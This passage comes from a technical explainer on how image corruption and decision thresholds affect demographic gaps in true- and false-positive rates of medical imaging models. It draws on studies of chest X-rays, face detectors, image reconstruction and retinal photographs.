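The TPR gap narrows by 6 points and the FPR gap widens by 6, although the ranking of patients is unchanged. An auditor who checked only equal opportunity would see an improvement, and one who checked only AUC would see no change. Moving the threshold to 2.0 completely reverses the effect of the corruption, but the original gaps remain because group B's scores are still 0.5 higher. Removing those gaps too requires separate thresholds of 2.0 for group A and 2.5 for group B.

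Hardt and colleagues say groups like these have "matching" ROC curves, meaning that the curves have the same shape but a given point on them corresponds to a different threshold in each group. They call curves "identical" only if the thresholds also agree. AUC cannot distinguish the two cases. This is a problem because, according to *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), fairness benchmarks on clinical data rely mainly on AUC measures.

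A cross-group AUC, which compares sick patients in one group with healthy patients in the other, does detect the difference in score level. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) uses this measure. In the example, a sick patient from group B outscores a healthy one from group A with probability 0.961, but a sick patient from group A outscores a healthy one from group B with probability 0.856. Adding 0.5 to every score changes neither number, so the measure detects an offset between groups but not a shift they share.

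Such offsets can come from the training data. *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* examines a model trained on data in which depression was more common in one sex. The model's scores differed between men and women, both among people with depression and among people without it. The paper attributes this to models learning to associate the condition with the characteristics of the group that has it more often. Unequal prevalence during training can thus create a gap in the scores, even though a change in prevalence after training does not affect the TPR or FPR, as the previous section showed.

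### A diagnostic procedure

With labelled clean images and corrupted copies of them, a hospital can find out which source is responsible.

1. Keep the threshold chosen on clean images and calculate each group's TPR and FPR on the corrupted ones. These are the gaps that patients would face if nobody noticed the corruption.
2. Choose one new threshold for everybody on the corrupted images, by the same rule as before, such as a fixed overall FPR. If the gaps return to their clean values, the corruption had shifted both groups' scores together.
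3. Give each group its own threshold so that all groups have the same FPR, then compare TPRs. If a gap disappears only at this step, one group's scores were higher than the other's. If a TPR gap remains, the model ranks one group less well, at least at that FPR.
4. Compare the groups' AUCs to see whether the ranking differs across the whole range of thresholds.

The table shows the results of these steps for the shift of 0.5 and for random noise with a standard deviation of 1 added only to group B's scores. The reset threshold keeps the overall FPR at its clean value of 11.3%, with equal numbers of healthy patients in the two groups.

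| | Clean | All scores 0.5 higher | Noise in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gap, original threshold | 0.150 | 0.092 | 0.069 |
| FPR gap, original threshold | 0.092 | 0.150 | 0.173 |
| TPR gap, common threshold reset | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.105 |
| FPR gap, common threshold reset | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.147 |
| TPR gap, FPR of 10% in each group | 0 | 0 | −0.211 |
| AUC, group A and group B | 0.921, 0.921 | 0.921, 0.921 | 0.921, 0.841 |

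At the original threshold, both corruptions narrow the TPR gap and widen the FPR gap, and group B keeps the higher TPR. But when each group has an FPR of 10% and the inputs are noisy, the model finds 76% of the sick patients in group A and only 55% in group B. Group B's higher TPR at the shared threshold came entirely from the model flagging more people.

The TPR gap splits exactly into these two parts. Write ROC(f) for a group's TPR at an FPR of f, and f_A and f_B for the two groups' FPRs at the shared threshold. Then

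TPR gap = [ROC_B(f_B) − ROC_B(f_A)] + [ROC_B(f_A) − ROC_A(f_A)].

The first bracket is the threshold part, the TPR that group B gains by operating at a different FPR from group A. The second is the ranking part. For the noisy scores, the threshold part is +0.294 and the ranking part is −0.226, which add up to the observed 0.069 apart from rounding. The split depends somewhat on the FPR chosen for the comparison. At group B's FPR of 24%, the ranking part is −0.142. Hospitals should therefore compare the groups at an FPR they would accept.

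Equal AUCs don't guarantee a gap of zero in step 3. Suppose a third group has the same distribution of scores for healthy patients as group A, but its sick patients' scores average 3.16 with a standard deviation of 2. Its AUC is also 0.921. At an FPR of 6.7% its TPR is 80%, against 69% in group A, while at an FPR of 50% group A has the higher TPR. The ROC curves cross, and these differences cancel in the AUC because it averages TPR over all FPRs.

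Real models often have both problems. *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning*, a study of Jordanian health records, reports an AUC of 0.854 in women and 0.757 in men. At the fixed threshold, the TPR was 76% in women and 90% in men, and the FPR was 20% in women and 51% in men. If the scores were roughly normal with equal spreads, men's TPR at an FPR of 20% would be between 56% and 66%, well below women's, so comparing only the TPRs at the fixed threshold would make the model look better for men. Sex-specific thresholds, which the study suggests, would reduce false alarms among men but could not make the model as good at detecting risk in men as in women.

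### Early evidence from chest X-rays

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, 2023) found that the gaps in a single type of neural network came mostly from the shared threshold. They trained it on two US datasets, CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from Boston, and set one threshold to give an overall FPR of 20%. For "No Finding" in the Boston data, the AUC was 0.85 for White and Black patients and 0.86 for Asian patients, but the FPR was 19% for White patients, 17% for Asian patients and 25% for Black patients. A false positive for this label is a missed case, so the model missed illness most often in Black patients. It also correctly identified healthy Black patients more often than healthy White patients, with TPRs of 80% and 75%.

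The gaps stayed much the same when each dataset was tested with the model trained on the other one, which suggested that the patients in the test sets were the cause. In new test samples that balanced race, age and prevalence, the FPRs moved to between 19% and 21% in the Boston data, and all three reached 20% in the Stanford data. Prevalence alone cannot change these rates, so age is a more likely explanation. Black patients in the Stanford data were on average five to eight years younger than the others, and the model's outputs for younger patients were closer to "No Finding".

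Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) was an exception. After the balancing, the model still found it in 72% of affected Black patients at Stanford, compared with 78% of White and 80% of Asian patients. The AUC was also lowest for Black patients, at 0.85. In Boston, Black patients again had the lowest TPR but had the highest AUC of the three groups. For this disease and type of network, the gap was therefore partly a ranking problem at Stanford and a threshold problem in Boston.

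### The 2026 comparison of 133 models

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether Glocker and colleagues' result holds beyond the original network, using 133 models and 702,206 chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images from 10 public datasets. They took 13 public encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and fitted a simple classifier to each encoder's output for each finding. Each model had one threshold, set to detect 80% of positive cases in a validation set. The race results below are for the 117 chest X-ray models, and each gap is the highest group value minus the lowest.

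| | Boston (MIMIC-CXR) | Stanford (CheXpert) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUC gap | 0 | 0 |
| Median AUC gap | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median critical value for the AUC gap | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| Models with a significant FPR gap | 107 | 54 |
| Median FPR gap | 0.118 | 0.059 |
| Median FPR gap expected by chance | 0.038 | 0.029 |

In Boston, the group with the highest FPR in the median model had 12 more false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding than the group with the lowest FPR. At Stanford, the difference was 6. No race gap in TPR was significant at either hospital, but groups with higher FPRs tended to have higher TPRs. In Boston, the race group with the lowest FPR also had the lowest TPR in 60 models, about twice the 29 expected by chance.

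The pattern is clearest among Boston patients under 40. The models had a median false-positive rate of 13% for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% for White patients, with median true-positive rates of 50% and 70% respectively. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spreads, these rates would put the average scores of positive and negative cases 1.13 standard deviations apart in the Hispanic or Latino group and 1.11 in the White group. The calculation is rough because the rates are medians over many models, but it suggests that the two groups' rates lie on nearly the same ROC curve.

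Changing the encoder made little difference. Lotfinia and colleagues built another 299 models on 22 encoders they trained themselves and one with random, untrained weights. None had a significant race gap in AUC within either hospital. The median FPR gap, averaged over the two hospitals, was 0.096 with encoders trained on racially balanced data, 0.093 with the untrained encoder and 0.092 with the public ones. Age doesn't seem to explain the whole gap either, though it might have in the earlier study. Within age bands of the same hospital, the race gap in FPR was still significant in 103 of the 117 models.

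With test patients from all hospitals combined, 40 of the 117 models had a significant race gap in AUC. This result was misleading because all the Hispanic or Latino patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races.

New thresholds alone would not fix the age gaps, however, because the models ranked patients less well in some age bands than in others. Within hospitals, the age gap in AUC was significant in 64 of the 117 models, and the age gap in FPR in 116. AUC also differed by insurance type in 59 models, but in none when patients were compared within age bands. Sex gaps in AUC were significant in only one of five chest X-ray datasets, in 8 of its 54 models. Seven of those eight models detected an enlarged heart.

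The models may rank some races less well than others even though no race gap in AUC was significant, because the test could have missed a sizeable gap. The critical value, roughly the smallest gap that the test would count as significant before a correction for testing many models, was 0.082 in Boston. A gap as large as the one that noise opened in the worked example could therefore have gone undetected. That gap was 0.080, and it lowered group B's TPR by 21 points at an FPR of 10%. For skin and retinal images, none of the 56 AUC comparisons was significant, but the typical critical values for skin type, race and ethnicity ranged from 0.074 to 0.097. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend testing whether the AUCs are equal to within a margin fixed in advance, which would need larger groups.

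### From clean to corrupted images

Lotfinia and colleagues' results are reason enough not to rely on AUC alone in a corruption test, although they did not corrupt any images. The results also suggest that many models have an offset between groups before any corruption, as in the worked example. In that case, even a corruption that shifts everyone's scores equally will change the TPR and FPR gaps.

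The finding that race groups differ mainly at the threshold may not hold for corrupted images. A shift in scores preserves the ranking of patients, but noise or blur can hide signs of disease and change the ranking, perhaps more in one group than in another. The study's statistical test resamples patients, and one check of that test illustrates the effect of such unequal damage. The researchers shuffled the race labels, so that any existing gap was due to chance, and then added noise to the scores of the smallest group. When the noise was as large as the natural spread of the scores, the median AUC gap was 0.078. The test detected a gap in AUC in 64% of runs and in FPR in only 33%, the reverse of the pattern on clean images. Because the noise was added to the scores rather than the images, the check doesn't show how often unequal damage occurs.

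A model's scores can shift when image quality changes. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, tested a breast cancer model on mammograms from three makes of scanner absent from its training data. The AUC remained stable on all three, but the balance between TPR and FPR changed substantially. Sharpening the images to imitate a manufacturer's software update also changed the balance immediately. They report results only for all patients together, so the effect on demographic gaps is unknown. The worked example suggests that the gaps would also change if the groups' scores already differed.

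### Separate thresholds for each group

If the model ranks both groups equally well, separate thresholds can close both gaps without retraining. Hardt and colleagues showed that equal opportunity requires one threshold per group, chosen to give the same TPR. Equalized odds also requires the same FPR, so the groups' ROC curves must meet at the chosen point. If they don't, the hospital has to randomise, for example by flagging a random subset of patients with middling scores. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* describes Threshold Optimizer, a software tool that does this automatically.

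Randomising cannot improve the ranking in the worse-served group. In the example with noise in group B, equalized odds at an FPR of 10% would require group A's TPR to drop from 76% to 55%. This levelling down would mean 21 more missed cases per 100 sick patients in group A and no benefit to group B. Under equal opportunity, the hospital could instead lower group B's threshold until its TPR reached 76%, but group B's FPR would then be 24%. The ranking should therefore be checked before anyone adjusts the thresholds.

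Separate thresholds also mean that two patients with the same score can receive different decisions. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the score implies the same risk of disease in both groups. Suppose 20% of each group in the worked example has the disease. On clean images, a patient who scores 1.5, the shared threshold, has a 40% chance of being sick in group A but only a 20% chance in group B. Thresholds of 1.5 for group A and 2.0 for group B equalise the error rates and also make the risk at the threshold 40% in both groups. In this example, therefore, the shared threshold treats patients with the same risk differently, and the separate thresholds do not.

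Equalising error rates conflicts with using the same risk cut-off for both groups when prevalence differs. If only 10% of group B has the disease, equal error rates require flagging patients in group B at a risk of 23% or higher and patients in group A at 40% or higher. Using a 40% cut-off for both would lower group B's TPR to 54%, 15 points below group A's. One argument for a common cut-off comes from net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives weighted by their harm. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) gives the weight as t/(1 − t) for a risk cut-off of t, so at 20% one detected case counts as much as four false alarms. If that trade-off is the same for every patient, the same risk cut-off should apply to everyone.

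In a 2022 study of statin prescribing, summarised in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Pfohl and others likewise favour models whose predicted risks are accurate in every group. They found that building fairness constraints into training typically did not improve performance or net benefit. Hospitals that care most about equal chances of detection may still prefer equal TPRs, but they should know what risk each threshold implies.

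Setting a separate threshold for each group requires data on which group each patient belongs to. The Jordanian records contained neither ethnicity nor socioeconomic status, so the researchers could examine only sex. In *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*, separate thresholds lowered performance for small groups such as patients under 30, probably because the thresholds overfitted a small validation sample.

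The law can also limit the use of such data. EU data protection law, for example, treats ethnic origin as a special category of data, which organisations may process only under listed exceptions. Using a different threshold for each race may count as discrimination, depending on the country and the purpose. If the offset comes from how staff take the images, a hospital can sometimes avoid using race by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view, as Lotter did in work that Lotfinia and colleagues cite.

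Thresholds can also become outdated when image quality changes. Suppose the hospital in the worked example has fixed thresholds of 1.5 for group A and 2.0 for group B, which give no gap on clean images. Gaps are again measured as group B minus group A.

| Corruption | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.5 to every score | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 0.5 to group B's scores only | 0.150 | 0.092 |
| Removes group B's original offset of 0.5 | −0.191 | −0.044 |

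The separate thresholds work better than a shared one when the corruption shifts both groups equally, although both groups' error rates still change. They fail when the corruption changes the offset. In the last row, the correction causes the gap, because a shared threshold of 1.5 would now give equal rates.

Thresholds often transfer badly in practice. In *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system*, thresholds chosen to give a TPR of at least 90% in one dataset gave TPRs between 74% and 97% in others, even though all the scanners came from the same manufacturer. *FairREAD* (Gao, Hao and Zhou, 2024) chose thresholds for eight groups, defined by sex, race and age, on the Stanford X-rays and tested the model on the Boston ones. Its measure of the equalized odds gap rose from 0.113 to 0.378 for an enlarged heart and from 0.077 to 0.166 for pleural effusion. The largest AUC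 difference between groups also grew for both conditions, so the transferred thresholds were probably only part of the cause.

One remedy is to recalibrate the scores whenever the equipment changes. Roschewitz and colleagues propose a method that needs no diagnoses. It finds each score's percentile among recent scores from the new scanner, then replaces the score with the one at the same percentile in a reference set from the old scanner. On the scanner with the worst shift, this raised TPR minus FPR from 0.30 to 0.65. About 250 patients were enough. The method assumes that prevalence is roughly the same in both sets. It also keeps patients in the same order, so it cannot correct a ranking that the new images have damaged.

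For the same reason, aligning a scanner's scores for all patients together removes a shift that the groups share but leaves any offset between them. Aligning every group to one common reference would overcorrect, because the model would then flag the same share of each group, which is demographic parity. Each group would therefore need its own clean reference. Getting 250 new scans from a group that makes up 5% of patients would also require about 5,000 new scans across all patients.

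Automatic recalibration doesn't remove the need for checks. Roschewitz and colleagues note that medical device rules restrict changes to an approved product, although developers can agree a protocol for later changes with the regulator. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* treats a new scanner model as a major change requiring full re-validation, and suggests running some of the same slides through the old and new systems. A hospital that also records patients' groups and diagnoses could compare each slide's two scores to see whether the new scanner has shifted everyone's scores, changed the offset between groups or reordered the patients within one group.

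## Experiments that corrupt medical images

Hospitals rarely have a sharp copy of each image blurred by a deteriorating scanner, but researchers can create such pairs by degrading clean images with software. Both versions show the same patients, so a change in the TPR or FPR gap cannot come from a different mix of ages or diseases.

A graded corruption test usually works as follows.

1. Take a test set that records each patient's diagnosis and group, and fix the model's threshold on the clean images.
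2. Apply one corruption, such as blur, at several levels of severity, and keep the diagnoses as they are.
3. Calculate each group's TPR and FPR at every level.
4. Subtract the gap on clean images from the gap at each level.

Experiments need several severity levels because a gap can widen under mild noise and narrow under severe noise, as it does in the Gaussian model. Some corruptions also have two directions, such as making an X-ray too dark or too bright, which may shift a model's scores in opposite ways. The levels are set arbitrarily, so level 3 blur may do far more or less damage than level 3 noise. It would be fairer to compare corruptions that lower AUC by the same amount than corruptions with the same level number.

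The test also scores the model against the original diagnosis, which still applies to the patient but may no longer be visible in the corrupted image. If blur has erased a small tumour, no reader could find it, so the miss results from the blur rather than a fault in the model.

### The template from face detection

An early large test of this kind used face detectors, programs that draw a rectangle around each face in a photograph. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) altered 66,662 photographs from four datasets with Hendrycks and Dietterich's 15 corruptions, at five levels each, including noise, blur, snow and pixelation. They ran the originals and the corrupted copies, 5,066,312 images in total, through three detectors sold by Amazon, Google and Microsoft and three published by academics.

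The datasets did not record the position of each face, so Dooley and colleagues treated a detector's output on the clean photograph as the correct answer. They scored its output on the corrupted version by how closely the rectangles it drew around faces matched those on the clean photograph. The score measures how much corruption changes the output, regardless of whether the clean-photograph output was correct.

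Measuring robustness by the share of clean-image detections that remain after corruption can make a poorly served group look well served. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 faces in group 1 and 60 of 100 in group 2 on clean photographs. With noise, it still finds 81 of those 90 and 57 of those 60. It has kept 90% of its detections in group 1 and 95% in group 2, so it appears more robust for group 2, even though it now misses 43 of the 100 faces in that group and 19 of the 100 in group 1.

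By this measure, noise affected the oldest people more than middle-aged people in every dataset and with every detector. It affected masculine-presenting people more in 19 of the 24 combinations of detector and dataset, and feminine-presenting people more in four. In the only dataset with skin-type ratings, noise affected darker-skinned people more with all six detectors. The commercial detectors did not have systematically smaller gaps between groups than the academic ones.

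The result for gender surprised Dooley and colleagues, because earlier audits had found that facial recognition worked less well for women. They suggest that hair may change how much of the picture a head fills, but they had no data to test this.

Five of the six detectors were less stable on dimly lit photographs than on bright ones, but the difference between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people fell to zero in dim light. This looks like levelling down, where a gap closes because results get worse for the group that had been doing better.

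All six detectors date from 2022 or earlier, so these figures do not describe current products. *FairSAM* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single number for the comparison, "Corrupted Degradation Disparity", which is the difference in how much performance two groups lose to corruption. Its proposed training method, which gives each group equal total weight, lowered this disparity on photographs of faces.

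Their definition of disparity has two weaknesses for a medical audit. It uses the size of each group's change but ignores the direction, so if one group's TPR rises by 5 points and the other's falls by 5, the disparity is zero even though the gap has changed by 10 points. It also compares results on corrupted test images with results on clean training images. Models often do better on images they were trained on, so some of the apparent damage could have nothing to do with corruption. Comparing clean and corrupted copies of the same test images avoids this second problem.

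### Brightness, contrast and blur in X-rays and skin photographs

Medical test sets include diagnoses, so researchers can measure actual errors in each group. Islam, Li and Glocker (2023), in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, measured these errors under five changes to the image: gamma (which mainly lightens or darkens the mid-tones), contrast, brightness, sharpness and Gaussian blur. Each change had six levels, and all except blur could be an increase or a decrease.

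Researchers trained models on X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert dataset and tested them on 38,240 others from the same source and about 55,000 from MIMIC-CXR in Boston. They also trained and tested models on ISIC, a collection of 52,710 photographs of skin lesions from five sites. They compared patients by race and sex for the X-rays, and by age and sex for the skin photographs.

The experiment compared four types of neural network. DenseNet and ResNet are convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring areas of the image. ViT and Swin are transformers, which divide the image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another.

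In most of the tests, AUC barely changed, but the TPR and FPR at a fixed threshold rose or fell together, as they do when there is a shared shift in scores. Islam and colleagues also report that the tests revealed a disparity for Black patients, who made up only 7% of the Stanford data.

The transformers had much steadier TPRs and FPRs than the convolutional networks. But this advantage depended heavily on pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large set of everyday photographs. ViT became substantially less robust when Islam and colleagues trained it on the medical images alone. The architecture may matter less than the pretraining.

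Lotfinia and colleagues found that replacing the encoder made little difference to race gaps on clean images. This is compatible with the 2023 result, because two models can have the same gap on clean images and behave very differently when the contrast changes.

Islam and colleagues also tried augmentation, which means training the models on copies of the images with randomly altered gamma, contrast and brightness. This made the models more robust, especially DenseNet, but mostly to those same three changes. With some architectures, it also made results worse for female patients. A hospital that adopts augmentation to protect against poor exposure should therefore recheck each group's error rates.

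The size of these subgroup effects is hard to determine because Islam and colleagues plot the changes in TPR and FPR but tabulate only AUC and F1 on clean images. F1 combines TPR with the share of flagged patients who are sick, so it depends on prevalence and cannot replace TPR and FPR.

Even before images are corrupted, the choice of network can substantially change the performance gap between age groups. For skin lesions, the pretrained DenseNet had an AUC of 0.80 in middle-aged patients and 0.70 in older ones, while the pretrained ViT had AUCs of 0.84 and 0.82.

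The plots also show only one positive and one negative level of each change, because performance changed steadily with severity. This is a reasonable way to summarise performance but not gaps, because in the Gaussian model a gap could widen and then narrow while both groups' TPRs fell steadily.

### Low-dose X-rays and accelerated MRI

Scanners often improve a poor image before anyone sees it. A low-dose X-ray or a fast MRI scan contains less information than a standard one, and a reconstruction model fills in the missing detail using patterns from its training data. US regulators have cleared more than 80 devices that do this. Reconstruction could remove noise that affects one group more, but it could also add detail that fits one group's anatomy better than another's.

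In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues degraded images, repaired them with a reconstruction model and passed the results to a diagnostic model trained on clean images. They used the Stanford X-rays, with 12 findings, and brain MRI scans from 501 patients with glioma, a type of tumour.

For the X-rays, they simulated doses of 100,000, 10,000 and 3,000 photons. A count of N photons varies randomly by about 1/√N of its value, so cutting the dose from 100,000 photons to 10,000 roughly triples the relative noise. For the MRI scans, they discarded measurements to imitate scanning 4, 8 or 16 times as fast.

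Three kinds of model repaired the images: a U-Net trained to minimise the average pixel error, a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained to produce images that a second network could not distinguish from real ones, and a diffusion model trained to remove noise in many small steps.

The diagnostic models' mean AUC across the 12 X-ray findings varied by only about 1% between noise levels. It was 0.85 on the original images and 0.83 or 0.84 on repaired images at the lowest dose, depending on the repair model. The losses were larger for findings that were harder to detect in the original images. At the lowest dose with the GAN, for example, the AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.80 for pneumonia, but only from 0.91 to 0.90 for an enlarged heart.

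Wohlrapp and colleagues then measured the equalized odds gap, the largest difference between any two groups in either true-positive rate or false-positive rate. With 12 findings and three repair models, they made 36 comparisons for each patient attribute.

| X-ray results at 10,000 photons | Sex | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant changes, out of 36 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Gap widened | 8 | 4 | 0 |
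| Gap narrowed | 0 | 8 | 0 |

About two of 36 comparisons would be significant by chance at the 5% significance level. The counts for sex and age are well above that, although the comparisons are not independent because they involve the same patients and diagnostic model.

Across all tasks, including MRI, the median change in the gap was a rise of 24% for sex, a fall of 2% for age and a rise of 3% for race. The average sex gap on the original images was only 0.05, so a 24% rise is about 1.2 percentage points. The average age gap was 0.17, so it was still much larger than the sex gap after the repair. Some individual gaps changed by about 5 points, which would affect many patients in a large screening programme.

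The measure may explain part of the contrast between sex and age. The gap is an absolute difference, so a small one has little room to shrink. If a model's TPR is 1 point higher in men and the repair shifts the difference by 3 points in either direction, the gap grows to either 4 points in favour of men or 2 points in favour of women. The same shift could widen a 17-point gap to 20 points or narrow it to 14.

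The lack of significant changes for race is weak evidence of stability. The measure compares the best-served of six groups with the worst-served, and the smallest group, American Indian or Alaska Native patients, had only 176 of the 56,810 people. About a fifth of those 176 would have been in the test set, and few would have had any given finding. When Wohlrapp and colleagues merged the two smallest groups into "Other", some changes for race did become significant. For the brain scans, no changes for sex or age were significant, but the test set had only about 100 patients.

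Wohlrapp and colleagues also tried to make the repair models fairer without changing the diagnostic model. One method trained the repair model on each combination of age, sex and race equally often. The other added a penalty for differences in error rates between groups. The median rise in the sex gap fell from 24% to 11% with equal representation and to 8% with the penalty. Given an average gap of 0.05, the rise fell from 1.2 percentage points to about 0.5 and 0.4. The methods barely reduced AUC on X-rays, but their effects on MRI were inconsistent. Most of the bias was already present in the diagnostic models, and the researchers conclude that developers should address it there first.

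The experiment leaves two questions open. The main fairness results come only from the middle noise level, so they do not show whether the gap keeps growing at lower doses. And the comparison is between original and repaired images, without results for noisy images that nobody has repaired. The total change in the gap has two parts:

repaired − original = (noisy − original) + (repaired − noisy).

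A rise of 1 point could mean that noise added 1 point and the reconstruction had no effect, or that noise added 5 and the reconstruction removed 4. A hospital deciding whether to use a reconstruction model needs to know which happened.

Earlier work on reconstruction measured image quality instead. *Unveiling Fairness Biases in Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2023) compared how closely reconstructed brain scans matched the originals across demographic groups. Differences in image quality are a poor predictor of missed disease. In the 2026 experiment, a standard measure of pixel accuracy fell by 9% on X-rays and 26% on MRI as noise increased, while diagnostic performance hardly changed.

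### Vision-language models for chest X-rays

Newer medical models often learn from both images and text. One common type, CLIP, places images and sentences in the same numerical space. A researcher can therefore test for pneumonia without training a new classifier, by comparing an X-ray with one phrase that names the disease and another that describes a normal chest.

*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six CLIP-based models on six conditions. Performance differed more by age than by sex or race. The estimates for Asian patients and for patients aged 18 to 25 were very uncertain because few patients in either group had each condition.

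The "robustness" in the title refers to chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), not to corrupted images. Five of the six models detected pneumothorax better when a drain was visible, so they may be recognising the treatment, which is of little use for undiagnosed patients. A corruption that hides the thin drain could lower the TPR even if the collapsed lung remained visible, but Sourget and colleagues did not test this.

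Their results suggest why corruption could change error rates abruptly. In three models, nearly all probabilities were close to 0.5. Two of these models still ranked patients fairly well, with mean AUCs of 0.83 and 0.78. When scores lie in such a narrow band, a small shift can push many patients across a threshold while the AUC stays the same.

Corruption also doesn't necessarily hide a patient's demographic group from a model. Sourget and colleagues cite work by Gichoya and others, who found that networks could identify patients' race even from heavily corrupted images. A model could therefore still treat groups differently even when the signs of disease are hard to see.

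### Poor retinal photographs and skin lesions

Simulated corruption may not resemble the images that clinics discard. *FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used real quality labels instead. It tested models for diabetic eye disease and glaucoma in 532 combinations of model, dataset, task and method. Two Brazilian datasets, one taken with mobile devices, recorded whether each retinal photograph was of adequate quality.

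For each model, they calculated the absolute difference in AUC, accuracy and other measures between good and poor photographs. They did this for all patients together rather than within age or sex groups, which would have been too small. For example, if 10% of 1,000 test photographs are poor and 20% of patients have the disease, there are about 20 poor photographs of diseased eyes. Splitting these evenly into two age groups leaves 10 in each, so one more missed case lowers a group's TPR by 10 percentage points.

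*FOCUS* therefore reports results on fairness and image quality, but none on whether poor photographs change a demographic gap. Its good and poor photographs also show different patients. Cataracts, for instance, cloud the photograph and are more common in older people. Real quality labels make a test more realistic, but the main advantage of simulated corruption is that it keeps the patients the same.

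The fairness results still help interpret corruption tests, because models with higher AUCs tended to have larger equalized odds gaps between older and younger patients. General-purpose image models with a fitted classifier had an average AUC of 0.83 and a fairness score of 0.90, where higher is better. General-purpose image-text models that relied only on written prompts had an average AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, and a fairness score of 0.93. So if corruption narrows a gap, an auditor should check whether the model has simply moved closer to guessing.

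Other recent tests show that overall results can depend strongly on the type of corruption and the training method. *Look at What Matters* (2026) measured agreement with expert grades of diabetic eye disease on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Training method | Clean | Loss from blur | Loss from half resolution | Loss from sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.648 | 0.053 | 0.059 | 0.065 |
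| New method | 0.704 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.036 |
| New method without training for consistency under degradation | 0.690 | 0.081 | 0.082 | 0.056 |

The two versions of the new method differ by only 0.014 on clean photographs, but one loses about 20 times as much as the other under blur. Even the better version loses nine times as much from sensor noise as from blur. These figures are averages over three datasets, so a small demographic group could lose much more than 0.004 without visibly changing the result.

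*MedFM-Robust* (2026) tests 40 perturbations across eight types of medical image. Of these, 28 are designed for particular types of scan, which makes them more relevant to hospitals than snow or fog. Models adapted by training a small number of extra weights lost nearly twice as much performance as fully retrained ones. The paper mainly compares models, tasks and training methods rather than patient groups.

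The 2021 paper *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* found that simple transformations such as rotation led to wrong predictions for 6.5% to 22% of skin lesions, depending on the dataset. Rotating a photograph removes almost no information, so these errors come from the models. The range pools all patients, so it does not show which patients' lesions the models got wrong.

Groups can also differ in the kind of disease they have. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* compared how robust radiologists and neural networks were to degraded images of two breast abnormalities, soft tissue lesions and microcalcifications (tiny deposits of calcium). Radiologists and networks appeared equally robust when the researchers combined the two types, but not when the researchers analysed each type separately.

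The same effect could produce a demographic gap. Suppose blur reduces a model's TPR for microcalcifications from 80% to 50% but leaves it at 80% for soft tissue lesions. If microcalcifications account for 60% of cancers in group 1 and 30% in group 2, the TPR falls to 62% in group 1 and 71% in group 2. This is a 9-point gap, even though the model detects each lesion type at the same rate in both groups. An auditor who knew the lesion types could identify this cause.

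### Why the experiments differ

Four of these studies bear most directly on group differences in degraded images.

| Study | Source of degradation | What it measured | Result for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dooley and colleagues | 15 simulated corruptions, five levels | Agreement with the clean output | Less stable for older, masculine-presenting and darker-skinned people |
| Islam and colleagues | Changes in exposure, contrast and sharpness, and blur | TPR, FPR and AUC | TPR and FPR shifted while AUC mostly held |
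| Wohlrapp and colleagues | Simulated low dose or fast scan, then repair | Largest TPR or FPR difference | Sex gaps tended to widen, age gaps more often narrowed |
| Restrepo and colleagues | Real photographs of poor quality | Overall difference between good and poor photographs | No group results for poor photographs |

The type of corruption probably explains some of the difference between the results of the two chest X-ray experiments. Changing brightness, contrast or gamma applies the same rule to every pixel. Unless the change is extreme, the signs of disease remain visible, but the image looks unlike those the model was trained on, so the model's scores can shift without much change in how it ranks the images. Photon noise is more likely to make that ranking less accurate. In the low-dose experiment, however, the models received the images only after processing had removed much of the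 noise.

Wohlrapp and colleagues tested fairness at a dose that lowered mean AUC by only 0.01 or 0.02, so their finding that the repair added little bias may not hold for a badly underexposed image. Islam and colleagues' corruptions also lowered AUC only slightly, yet the error rates changed visibly. AUC is therefore not a reliable way to judge whether a test was severe enough to reveal a change in the gaps.

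The threshold may account for some of the remaining difference. Islam and colleagues kept it fixed. Wohlrapp and colleagues chose a threshold that made TPR and specificity (1 minus FPR) about equal in a validation set, but they do not say whether they chose it again for the repaired images. If they did, this would have offset any score shift shared by all patients.

Even with the same images and threshold, whether an experiment reports a change can depend on the measure. In the earlier example where a corruption added 0.5 to every score, the TPR gap narrowed and the FPR gap widened. Plots of TPR and FPR, like those of Islam and colleagues, would show both changes, but the equalized odds gap used by Wohlrapp and colleagues would stay the same, because it is the larger of the two gaps, which was 0.150 before and after the corruption.

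## Inputs that are noisier for one group than another

Most controlled experiments add the same noise or blur to every group's inputs. In hospitals, the amount of noise often depends on the patient. Skin colour affects some sensors, very ill patients have their X-rays in bed instead of standing up, and people who cannot afford a doctor have fewer diagnoses on file. If one group's inputs are noisier, a TPR or FPR gap can open even when the same noise would affect the model's performance equally in both groups.

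### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

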